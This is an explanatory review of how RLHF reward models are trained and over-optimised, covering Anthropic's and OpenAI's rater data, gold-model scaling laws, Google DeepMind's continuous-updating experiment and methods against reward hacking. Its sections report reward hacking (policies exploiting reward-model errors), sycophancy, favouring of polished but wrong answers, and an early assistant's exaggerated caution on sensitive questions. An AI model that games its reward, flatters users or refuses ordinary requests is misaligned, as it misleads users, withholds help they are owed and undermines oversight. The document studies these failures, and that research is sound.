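Anthropic hired US-based workers through Mechanical Turk and others through Upwork, a freelancing site. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and raised varied topics, expecting them to judge answers well too. They did not select workers based on whether their choices agreed with anyone else's.

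A rater typed a request, such as a question or a text to edit, into a chat window. The assistant gave two answers, and the rater used a scale to mark which was more helpful and honest and how strongly they preferred it. The conversation continued from the chosen answer and typically produced about four comparisons. The researchers discarded choices at the weakest setting and counted all the others equally, regardless of strength.

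In a second task, called red teaming, raters tried to provoke harmful answers. They chose the more harmful of the two answers, and the researchers trained the reward model to prefer the other.

### From choices to a new assistant

Bai and colleagues call their reward model a preference model. They started with an ordinary language model and trained it first on preferences from public websites, such as votes on answers, and then on the raters' comparisons. It takes the whole conversation as input and gives a score at the end of the last answer. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

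For helpfulness, people preferred the higher-scoring answer about as often as the model's scores implied. The model was less reliable when both answers had high scores. According to the researchers' fitted formula, its accuracy is about 72% with 80,000 helpfulness comparisons and rises by about one percentage point each time the data doubles.

The policy then trained with PPO. It wrote one answer of at most 128 tokens to the end of an existing conversation and received the reward

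r = (preference model's score) − 0.001 · KL

The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1, which is small compared with a one-point change in the preference model's score. The penalty therefore did little to stop the policy from changing in whatever way raised that score. Raters' conversations supplied 137,000 of the prompts, and a language model generated another 369,000. No person judged the answers during this stage, so every advantage estimate depended on the preference model's scores.

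### Why the raters needed newer answers

As the policy improves, it produces answers unlike those the raters compared, so the unchanged preference model's scores become less reliable.

Bai and colleagues looked for this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained a policy on the first model's scores and used the second model to check it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, because the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. The test probably understates the problem, because both models were trained on comparisons from the same raters and could share many errors.

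The remedy was to collect comparisons of answers from the newest assistants. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could, had raters compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the preference model and the policy. They called this online training, although each round trained new models instead of updating the old ones. (In 2026, Google DeepMind tried updating after every batch.) Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers gave raters several versions of the assistant at once.

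| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant, before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Assistants from about five weeks of online training | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The accuracies measure only how often the preference model ranked two answers in the same order as the raters, on comparisons it had not seen in training. The final model agreed with the raters on only about two-thirds of the pairs from the newest assistants. Some of the disagreements must be rater errors, since good answers are harder to tell apart.

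Bai and colleagues tested whether newer comparisons were more useful by training two assistants on equal amounts of helpfulness data with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the initial assistant, and the other used about 15,000 from each row of the table. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant, so the gain did not come from having more data.

The experiment supports collecting comparisons on better answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. A third of the mixed data came from choosing the best of several answers, which requires no reinforcement learning. The group of raters also changed during the project, and the researchers expected that its quality had improved, so the newer comparisons may have been better partly because better raters made them.

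Even with fresh data, the preference model predicted larger improvements than raters reported. Much of the gap arose because the predictions were based on different conversations from those in the raters' tests. During training, the policy added one answer to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the tests the assistants being compared had written the earlier answers too. When the researchers scored the test conversations instead, the predictions were much closer to the raters' judgements. A preference model can therefore become outdated when the assistant's conversations change, as well as when its answers do.

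### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, over much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain in score therefore required about four times the divergence.

They explain this with an approximation for small changes. If a change to the policy has size δ, the average reward changes in proportion to δ, because nobody has yet optimised the initial policy for that reward. The KL divergence between the initial and changed policies is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so it grows in proportion to δ². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

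The same approximation shows what better advantage estimates are worth. Suppose training changes the log-probability of each answer to a prompt in proportion to its estimated advantage. The true reward then rises by

c · σ · √(2 · KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards of the policy's answers and c is the correlation between the estimated and true advantages. With σ at 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.02, perfect estimates raise the average reward by 0.04. Estimates with a correlation of 0.5 raise it by 0.02 for the same amount of movement, and estimates with a negative correlation lower it.

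Bai and colleagues observed the straight line in the learned score. The line can continue after c has fallen to zero, because the policy is still getting better at earning that score.

### InstructGPT and disagreement between raters

OpenAI had published its work on InstructGPT a month earlier. It had hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test that covered sensitive content and agreement with the researchers. The contractors mostly judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, whereas Anthropic's raters judged answers to their own requests. The contractors therefore had to guess what the customers wanted, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they could guess wrong.

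Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, but the pairs are not independent, because one misjudged answer affects every pair that contains it. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Training on all the pairs from a prompt in one step fixed this. Most of the comparisons covered answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the feedback was largely offline.

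OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed on about 77%, so the screening does not explain the agreement. At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured agreement between employees and hired workers rather than among people doing the same job, and because the topics differed. Anthropic found that raters who discussed harder subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, so dismissing raters for disagreement could have removed those who asked the most demanding questions.

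Some disagreement comes only from carelessness or uncertainty. Suppose every pair has one correct choice and each rater independently picks it with the same probability. Agreement of 73% then means that each rater is right about 84% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out errors of this kind. OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons to save money, so it could not see which pairs divided raters.

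### Who the raters were

Other disagreement comes from people wanting different things, and more labels will not remove it. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. A reward model fitted to all their choices would score short answers about 0.41 higher, just as it would if every rater mildly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then push the assistant towards short answers for everyone. Short answers would get positive advantages and long answers negative ones, which is the wrong way round for the 40% who prefer long answers.

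It therefore matters who the raters are. In a survey of 28 of Anthropic's selected workers, 23 were aged 25 to 44, none were over 54, and 19 were white. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Its customers also influenced the data through their prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The researchers influenced the data too, by writing the instructions and answering contractors' questions about difficult cases.

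OpenAI tested whether its reward models depended on particular contractors by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on comparisons from four and testing on those from the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used in training. The second, unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the first group did. The reward model had therefore learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so these results do not show how well the model would predict the wider public's choices.

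### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's two tasks collected comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. Training on a mixture of the two worked better, especially for large models, perhaps because they could distinguish the two kinds of request. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

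An early version of the assistant, trained with a reward that balanced helpfulness and harmlessness poorly, answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution and recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight unhappiness. Its harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the data, but its helpfulness scores could still rise.

Bai and colleagues traced part of the problem to the red-teaming task. Because raters chose the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from it, the data contained few examples of a good response later in a dangerous conversation. The preference model learned that refusing was better than helping with a crime, but it learned little about the difference between a curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation, so its scores gave the policy little reason to prefer the explanation. Training on a larger share of helpfulness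 prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers recommended that raters choose the best answer in future.

OpenAI resolved the conflict by instructing contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Training therefore rewarded some answers that the evaluations were meant to penalise.

### Length and style

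A rater may prefer a long answer because it contains more useful information. The reward model is trained on the rater's choice without the reason for it, and length is an easy feature to learn. If the model's scores increase with length itself, padding an answer raises its estimated advantage without making it more useful.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods. Smaller models, and models kept close to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A policy can still exploit other simple features when one is no longer rewarded.

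Style can mislead raters in similar ways. Anthropic told its raters that lying was unhelpful, but they still often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. In one test, the preference model scored a confident but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. OpenAI's InstructGPT instead hedged even on simple questions. OpenAI's researchers suspect this is because contractors had been told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Later experiments measured how often persuasive wrong answers fool raters. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, became a serious problem once companies trained on users' reactions.

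### Measuring over-optimisation with a "gold" reward model

Measuring the gap between learned scores and human judgement takes a lot of human work because people have to keep judging new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model had 6 billion parameters, and they called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

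They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold score throughout. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and R is the gain over the initial policy. The first term, α · d, is the straight line in √KL, and the term with β bends it downwards. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

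d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gain equals β · d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4. If β is 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20. A modest reduction in β therefore lets the policy move much further before it starts getting worse. The formula also predicts that all the gain will be gone at e² times the KL divergence of the peak, or about 7.4 times. It does not hold very near the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

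At the peak, moving the policy in the direction that raises the learned score no longer raises the gold score. Beyond the peak, following the estimated advantages lowers the gold score overall, though some individual advantages will still have the correct sign.

Gao and colleagues considered whether random error in the learned score could explain the curve. Suppose the learned score equals the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed. An answer with a learned score one point above average is then, on average, only half a point above average in gold score. The policy would improve less than expected, but it would never get worse on average. Since the gold scores did fall, the reward model must also have made errors of another kind, such as consistently overrating certain unusual answers.

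The researchers set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. Adding it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although it gained less from training.

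Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, where the policy generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. It peaked at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, so the amount of divergence that is safe for one method doesn't indicate how much is safe for another.

The 2024 paper on direct alignment algorithms found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods without a separate reward model when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

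### How more comparisons move the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Repeating the same data four times did not help, while four times as much new data helped substantially. But α and β did not change regularly enough with the amount of data to give a formula for the position of the peak.

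Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the gain. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

When the KL divergence K is small, the policy can still learn more from the comparisons, and the gain is proportional to the square root of K. Once K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further movement brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The useful limit on K therefore grows very slowly with the data. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

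The argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from choosing the best of many draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and give the policy no information about the quality of the rest, which limits its gain. Separately, no policy within the limit K can gain more than σ√(2K). Bai and colleagues had guessed in 2022 that their straight line might be an upper bound of this kind.

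Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They optimised using best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities. Because reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence much faster, log M should not be used as a limit for PPO without further tests.

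The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen before anything is known about the quality of the answers. Weekly rounds break that assumption, because each round compares answers from a policy already trained on earlier rounds. New comparisons could therefore be more useful than the formula predicts, which would fit the result of Anthropic's experiment with equal amounts of data.

In their analysis, if raters make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gain still grows in the same way with M and K, although the noise can make it smaller. An answer compared with many others gets a reliable score from its share of wins, even when single comparisons are unreliable. This is reassuring about careless or uncertain raters, but it does not cover raters who want different things, because every label in the model is a noisy report of the same underlying reward.

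### AI labels in place of human ones

The gold models in these experiments already label pairs in place of human raters, and they do it easily. The 70-billion-parameter model could label nearly twice as many pairs as Anthropic's raters produced in the whole 2022 project. But the AI labels here are correct by definition, so the results cannot show whether such labels are a good substitute for human ones.

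On the sample of about 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did. The model had learned only from raters and agreed with them best of all, but it probably matched the researchers more often because it had averaged over many raters' choices and so made fewer random errors than any one rater. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model chose correctly 86% of the time, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. Its most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, where it chose a polished but misleading answer over a truthful but less helpful one.

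An AI labeller of this kind can therefore reduce the variance of the advantage estimates without reducing their bias. It applies one standard consistently, which removes the differences between strict and lenient raters. But if that standard overvalues polish, the error will affect every comparison, and collecting more labels will not correct it. Agreement with researchers is also only indirect evidence of the labeller's quality, because training will push the policy toward answers that the labeller gets wrong.

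Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced only part of the human feedback. People still compared answers for helpfulness, while AI feedback taught the assistant to be harmless. For comparison, the researchers also trained new preference models and assistants on human feedback for both qualities. Harmlessness had caused the most trouble in the earlier data. When Bai and colleagues had tried asking raters to choose the less harmful answer, some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and made mistakes. An AI labeller avoids that confusion because it can judge a conversation without having to provoke anything.

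## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment with continuous updating

Anthropic collected comparisons on a new assistant about once a week. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a much shorter cycle, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method, together with a rule for picking which answers to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary training on 200,000. However, an AI model, rather than people, made the choices and graded the results.

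### Four ways to collect the choices

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It had learned from examples how to answer requests but had not yet been trained on preferences. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and for each prompt they used, they collected one choice between two answers. To make the answers vary, the policy picked each token at random from its five most likely options.

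| Method | Answers that the rater compares | When the models train |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | From scratch after every 400 batches of 64 |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | After every batch of 64 |
| Online with chosen queries | The most informative two of 16 by the current policy | After every batch of 64 |

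Periodic training works much like Anthropic's weekly rounds, with 25,600 choices in each period. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods give larger improvements, but that training new models so often becomes too expensive. The online methods avoid this by adjusting the existing models.

### Subtracting one half

After each batch, the reward model trains on the new choices with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. It then supplies the signal for the policy. When the algorithm pairs an answer y with another answer y′, the basic update is

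Δθ = ( P(y preferred to y′) − ½ ) · ∇ log π(y|x) − β · ∇KL( π_anchor ‖ π )

P is the reward model's predicted probability that y is preferred to y′. If the reward of y is 0.85 higher than that of y′, P is about 0.70 and y gets a signal of 0.70 − 0.50, or +0.20. The algorithm also processes the pair in reverse order, so y′ gets 0.30 − 0.50, or −0.20.

These signals behave like advantages. An answer's reward is, in effect, its chance of beating another answer from the same policy. A policy that competes with itself wins half the time on average, so the value of every prompt is ½. Subtracting ½ from the reward gives the right advantage on average, without a value model or a group average, as long as the pairs are random and the reward model's predictions are correct.

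A single opponent makes the estimate noisy, though. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the answer at 0.6 is better than average, and its signal is correctly positive when averaged over all opponents. But in a single pair, it gets about +0.10 against the answer at 0.2 and about −0.02 against the answer at 0.7.

The signal always stays between −0.5 and +0.5. A reward gap of 3 gives about +0.45, and a gap of 6 gives almost +0.50. A reward model that greatly overrates an answer therefore does little more damage than one that moderately overrates it.

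In the online methods, the policy trains on two pairs of answers for each prompt in a batch. One is the pair that the rater compared, and the other consists of the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the sixteen. The policy then generates sixteen answers to each of 64 further prompts and, without consulting the rater, trains on the best and worst by predicted reward and on the second-best and second-worst. The rater has therefore judged only about a quarter of the pairs that train the policy. Even for those, the training signal is the reward model's prediction, so one careless choice by the rater affects the policy only through a small change in the reward model.

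Pairing the best and worst of sixteen answers helps get the signs right. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the best is almost certainly above the policy's average and the worst below it. But, as in best-of-n sampling, an answer can also rank first because the reward model overrates it.

The second term in the update is a KL penalty whose reference model is a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, rather than the starting policy. This limits how fast the policy changes but still allows it to move a long way over thousands of batches.

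### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the damage, and so did a lower learning rate, but both gave worse results than the remedy they chose. They added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal:

P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε

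The paper does not give the size of ε. If ε were 0.02, the signals in the example would change from +0.20 to +0.22 and from −0.20 to −0.18.

The nudge's benefit is surprising, because adding a constant to every signal is the same as lowering the baseline, which does not change the average update when the answers are random samples from the policy. Asghari and colleagues show the benefit without explaining it in detail. One possible explanation is that making a bad answer less likely frees up probability, which may go to text that the policy has not written and the reward model has not scored. The nudge counteracts this by raising the probability of everything the policy did write. Its effect does not average out here, because each token is drawn from only the five most likely and many of the pairs are not random.

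The nudged signal is a slightly worse estimate of the advantage. With ε at 0.02, an answer with a 49% chance of winning gets +0.01 when it should get −0.01. Training still improves, so whether a policy learns well depends on more than the accuracy of the advantages.

### Finding the pair that teaches most

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, but the rater judges only one. The fourth method picks that pair by estimating where the reward model is uncertain.

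In a reward model, a large network turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small "head" turns those numbers into a reward. Asghari and colleagues added 100 extra heads, which increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each extra head combines the main estimate with the outputs of two small networks, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the choices. The random networks keep the heads' predictions different where there is little data, while training brings them together where there is plenty.

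For every pair, each head predicts the chance that the rater will prefer the first answer. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Suppose all the heads predict 50% for one pair, while for another pair half of them predict 20% and the other half 80%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but the variance is zero for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. The rater's choice on the first pair would provide little information, because all the heads give its two answers equal chances, while a choice on the second would show which heads predicted more accurately.

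The rule also tends to avoid pairs with an obvious winner. If two heads' estimates of the reward gap differ by a small amount d, their predicted probabilities differ by about P(1 − P) · d, where P is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 · d when P is 50%, but less than 0.05 · d when P is 95%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the statistics of experimental design to reach a similar conclusion, that good comparisons for a reward model cover varied answers and have moderate differences in reward.

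In one example, the task is to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The rule gives the lowest priority to comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and the highest to comparing "positive" with "Neutral." This shows that the rule favours pairs of answers with different meanings. It does not show that the heads had learned where their predictions were unreliable, because the researchers produced the example before the heads had learned from any choices.

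### The tenfold result

The researchers graded each policy by having it answer 1,000 new prompts and comparing its answers with the starting policy's. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the graded policy's answer. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and online training with chosen queries did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result that offline training reached with 200,000.

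The offline and online methods differed in several ways, so fresh judgements may not account for the whole gain. The offline policy trained on random pairs, without the nudge or the extreme pairs. Some of the gain may come from a better way of training the policy on the same reward model. The researchers do say that they tuned each method by trial and error. The periodic method offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same training procedure as the offline one, but with newer answers. However, its first period ends at 25,600 choices, after the best method has matched offline training. Much shorter periods would have shown more clearly how much of the gain depends on updating after every batch.

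Comparing the two online methods better isolates the effect of choosing queries. The version with chosen queries also has a more complex head, but the researchers found that such a head did not improve the other methods.

The headline claim of a 1,000-fold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate w after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in choices multiplies the share of lost comparisons by the same factor, 10^(−b). If the best method has a larger b than offline training, its advantage keeps growing. The projection is that it will need a million choices to match what offline training achieves with a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline method received in the experiment.

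This projection is sensitive to small errors. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices to a 1,000-fold gain at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the best method as for offline training. If the ratio were 2, the gain at a million choices would be 500-fold, and if it were 1.8, about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate than the best method, no number of choices would let it catch up, and the gain would be undefined.

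### What the simulated rater leaves out

The simulated rater is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, and trained on real human feedback. It chooses between two answers at random, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers wanted a rater whose preferences were too complex for the smaller models to copy easily, and hoped the results would then carry over to human raters.

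Using the same model as rater and grader is a reasonable way to measure how quickly an algorithm learns a fixed set of preferences. But, as with Gao and colleagues' gold models, it cannot show whether people would like the answers.

The simulated rater also follows exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, applies one standard throughout, and never gets tired. Real raters sometimes have different preferences, and they may find the selected pairs harder to judge than random ones. If they often make mistakes on those pairs, selecting queries could lose some of its benefit.

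The researchers could have used the simulator to test the advantages directly. It can score any number of answers to a prompt, so they could have estimated the policy's true average score and counted how often the training signals had the right sign, as other experiments do with known rewards. Instead, they report only win rates. They also state that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work. The prompts come from an internal collection, and the paper omits the size of the nudge, among other details, so outside researchers cannot easily check the tenfold figure.

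### Fresh answers and fresh judgements

An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), used "online" in a different sense. It tested two ways of using one fixed set of comparisons. The offline method trained the policy directly on those comparisons. The online method first trained a preference model on them, then had the policy write new answers for the preference model to compare. An 11-billion-parameter model took the place of human raters, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

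On all four datasets, the online method generally achieved a higher win rate for the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and a higher peak win rate. Both methods started from the same judgements, so this result was not obvious in advance.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations. To see whether the online method's advantage came from covering a wider range of answers, they saved all the comparisons from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them. On three of the four datasets, this barely improved on ordinary offline training. Heavy shuffling hurt performance but slight shuffling did not, so it matters that the policy learns from answers close to those it currently writes. Training a new policy on better answers, using pairs from a fully trained online policy, also left its win rate low.

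By this definition, all four of Asghari and colleagues' methods are online, because in each the policy trains on its own new answers. Their "offline" method is offline only in that the rater never judges those answers. The tenfold gain therefore comes on top of the gap that Tang and colleagues measured. Tang and colleagues also found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers in the original comparisons, which is a reason to expect a further gain. New answers can correct that loss of accuracy only if a rater judges them.

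### Does choosing the pair help?

Other experiments on choosing queries have had mixed results. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of selecting two answers from a pool written by 30 language models, with another language model as the judge. One method, InfoMax, resembles Asghari and colleagues' rule because it selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Melikidze's team used the selected pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

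| Selection method | Policy's gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS (one answer likely to be good, one likely to be bad) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible gap in quality) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for training the policy. For training the reward model, the two differed by less than 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a significant difference. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked best overall among the methods that needed only two judged answers. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

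This does not necessarily contradict Asghari and colleagues. In DPO, the policy learns directly from the pair that the judge compared, so it learns little from an uncertain pair of similar answers. Asghari and colleagues use the uncertain pair mainly to teach the reward model, and they train the policy mostly on the best and worst answers, which have a large gap between them. Reward models and policies may need different pairs. Even so, InfoMax only tied with random selection for reward models, which is weak support for choosing uncertain pairs.

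Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO. Their rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs whose rewards, as estimated by the policy itself, differ most. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it did not reliably raise the win rate above that of random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern model's answers are already varied enough for random pairs to teach it well. They tested only one selection rule, which differs from Google DeepMind's, so their result is more a reason for caution about active selection in general than a test of Google DeepMind's method.

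They also found that, with a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Win rates can therefore be high despite serious damage, which is a reason for caution about the Google DeepMind result, since it rests on win rates alone. Active selection did, however, prevent some collapses in the weakest model.

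### Rewarding the policy for exploring

Choosing which pair of answers to compare helps only if the policy has written answers worth comparing. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the best kind of answer, that kind will almost never be among the sixteen answers. An exploration bonus changes the training objective so that the policy tries unfamiliar answers more often.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on past comparisons. They represent each answer by 512 numbers taken from a language model's internal state, and let ψ be the difference between two answers. The bonus depends on

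b = γ · √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )

where V adds up the differences in all past comparisons and γ sets the scale. The formula gives a large b when few earlier comparisons differed in the same way. If all n past comparisons had exactly the same difference of size 1, and V started at 1, then b would be γ/√(1 + n). It would fall to half its starting value after three comparisons and to a tenth after 99.

After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 74.1% with the exploration bonus, compared with 72.5% with ordinary online DPO. A reward model supplied the choices and graded the results. Doubling the weight of the bonus reduced the win rate to 72.4%, eliminating the gain. In a separate test on programming problems, where running the code decided which answer was better, the share of easy problems solved rose from 57.6% to 62.5%, and the share of hard ones from 8.7% to 9.7%.

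A bonus can also fail to encourage exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that one earlier theoretical formulation has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Under related penalties, it pushes the policy back towards the reference model. The formulation raises the reward that the best policy could earn after the penalty is subtracted, and the easiest way to do that is to raise rewards for answers that the reference model already favours. Practical versions of these methods had worked because they departed from the theory.

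Li and colleagues' corrected bonus favours answers that have a low probability under the policy. It raised win rates by roughly one to three percentage points over DPO under the usual penalty. A reward model again supplied the preferences. The benefit was larger when good answers were rare. In mathematics, the team trained a model only on problems it had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. The share of test problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62%.

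### Evidence from real raters

No trial with real raters appears to have confirmed the tenfold gain, partly because of the cost. *ActiveDPO* (2025), another method for selecting comparisons, starts from human preferences but uses a reward model to label the new answers in each round, because paying people to judge them would be too expensive. Continuous updating is also hard to run with human raters because they must finish each batch of 64 before the policy can write the next, so 20,000 choices require more than 300 rounds of judging.

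Human raters in experiments by Ziegler and colleagues and by Anthropic preferred models trained on newer answers, which supports the direction of Google DeepMind's result but not its size. Neither experiment updated the policy after every small batch or used a model's uncertainty to choose what people should judge.

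## Experiments that check advantages against the true reward

A few experiments check advantage estimates against a reward that the researchers treat as true. That reward usually comes from a larger reward model, an answer key or a measured result.

### Advantages whose sign is easy to flip

If a reward model overrates a poor summary, a true advantage of −0.1 can become an estimated advantage of +0.2, and training then makes the summary more likely instead of less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that such sign flips often cause reward hacking, where a policy earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), gives less weight to answers whose advantage signs would flip after a small change to the reward model.

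The reward model's head multiplies each number that it receives from the main network by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of these numbers, called features, and w is the list of weights, the advantage of answer j in a group is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

where h̄ is the average of the group's features. Moving the weights by a distance ε can change this advantage by at most ε times the distance between h_j and h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

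Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small when an answer scores close to the group's average, or when its features are unlike those of the other answers. The certificate covers only changes to the head, because covering the whole network requires a separate gradient for every answer, which took too much memory. To a first approximation, the head-only radius is never smaller than the full one, so it can make a sign look safer than it is. Even so, when the researchers added random noise to every parameter of the reward model, answers with a larger radius kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

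SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. With ε at 0.1, three answers might fare as follows.

| Advantage | Distance from the group's average features | Radius | Weight | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| +0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.2 |

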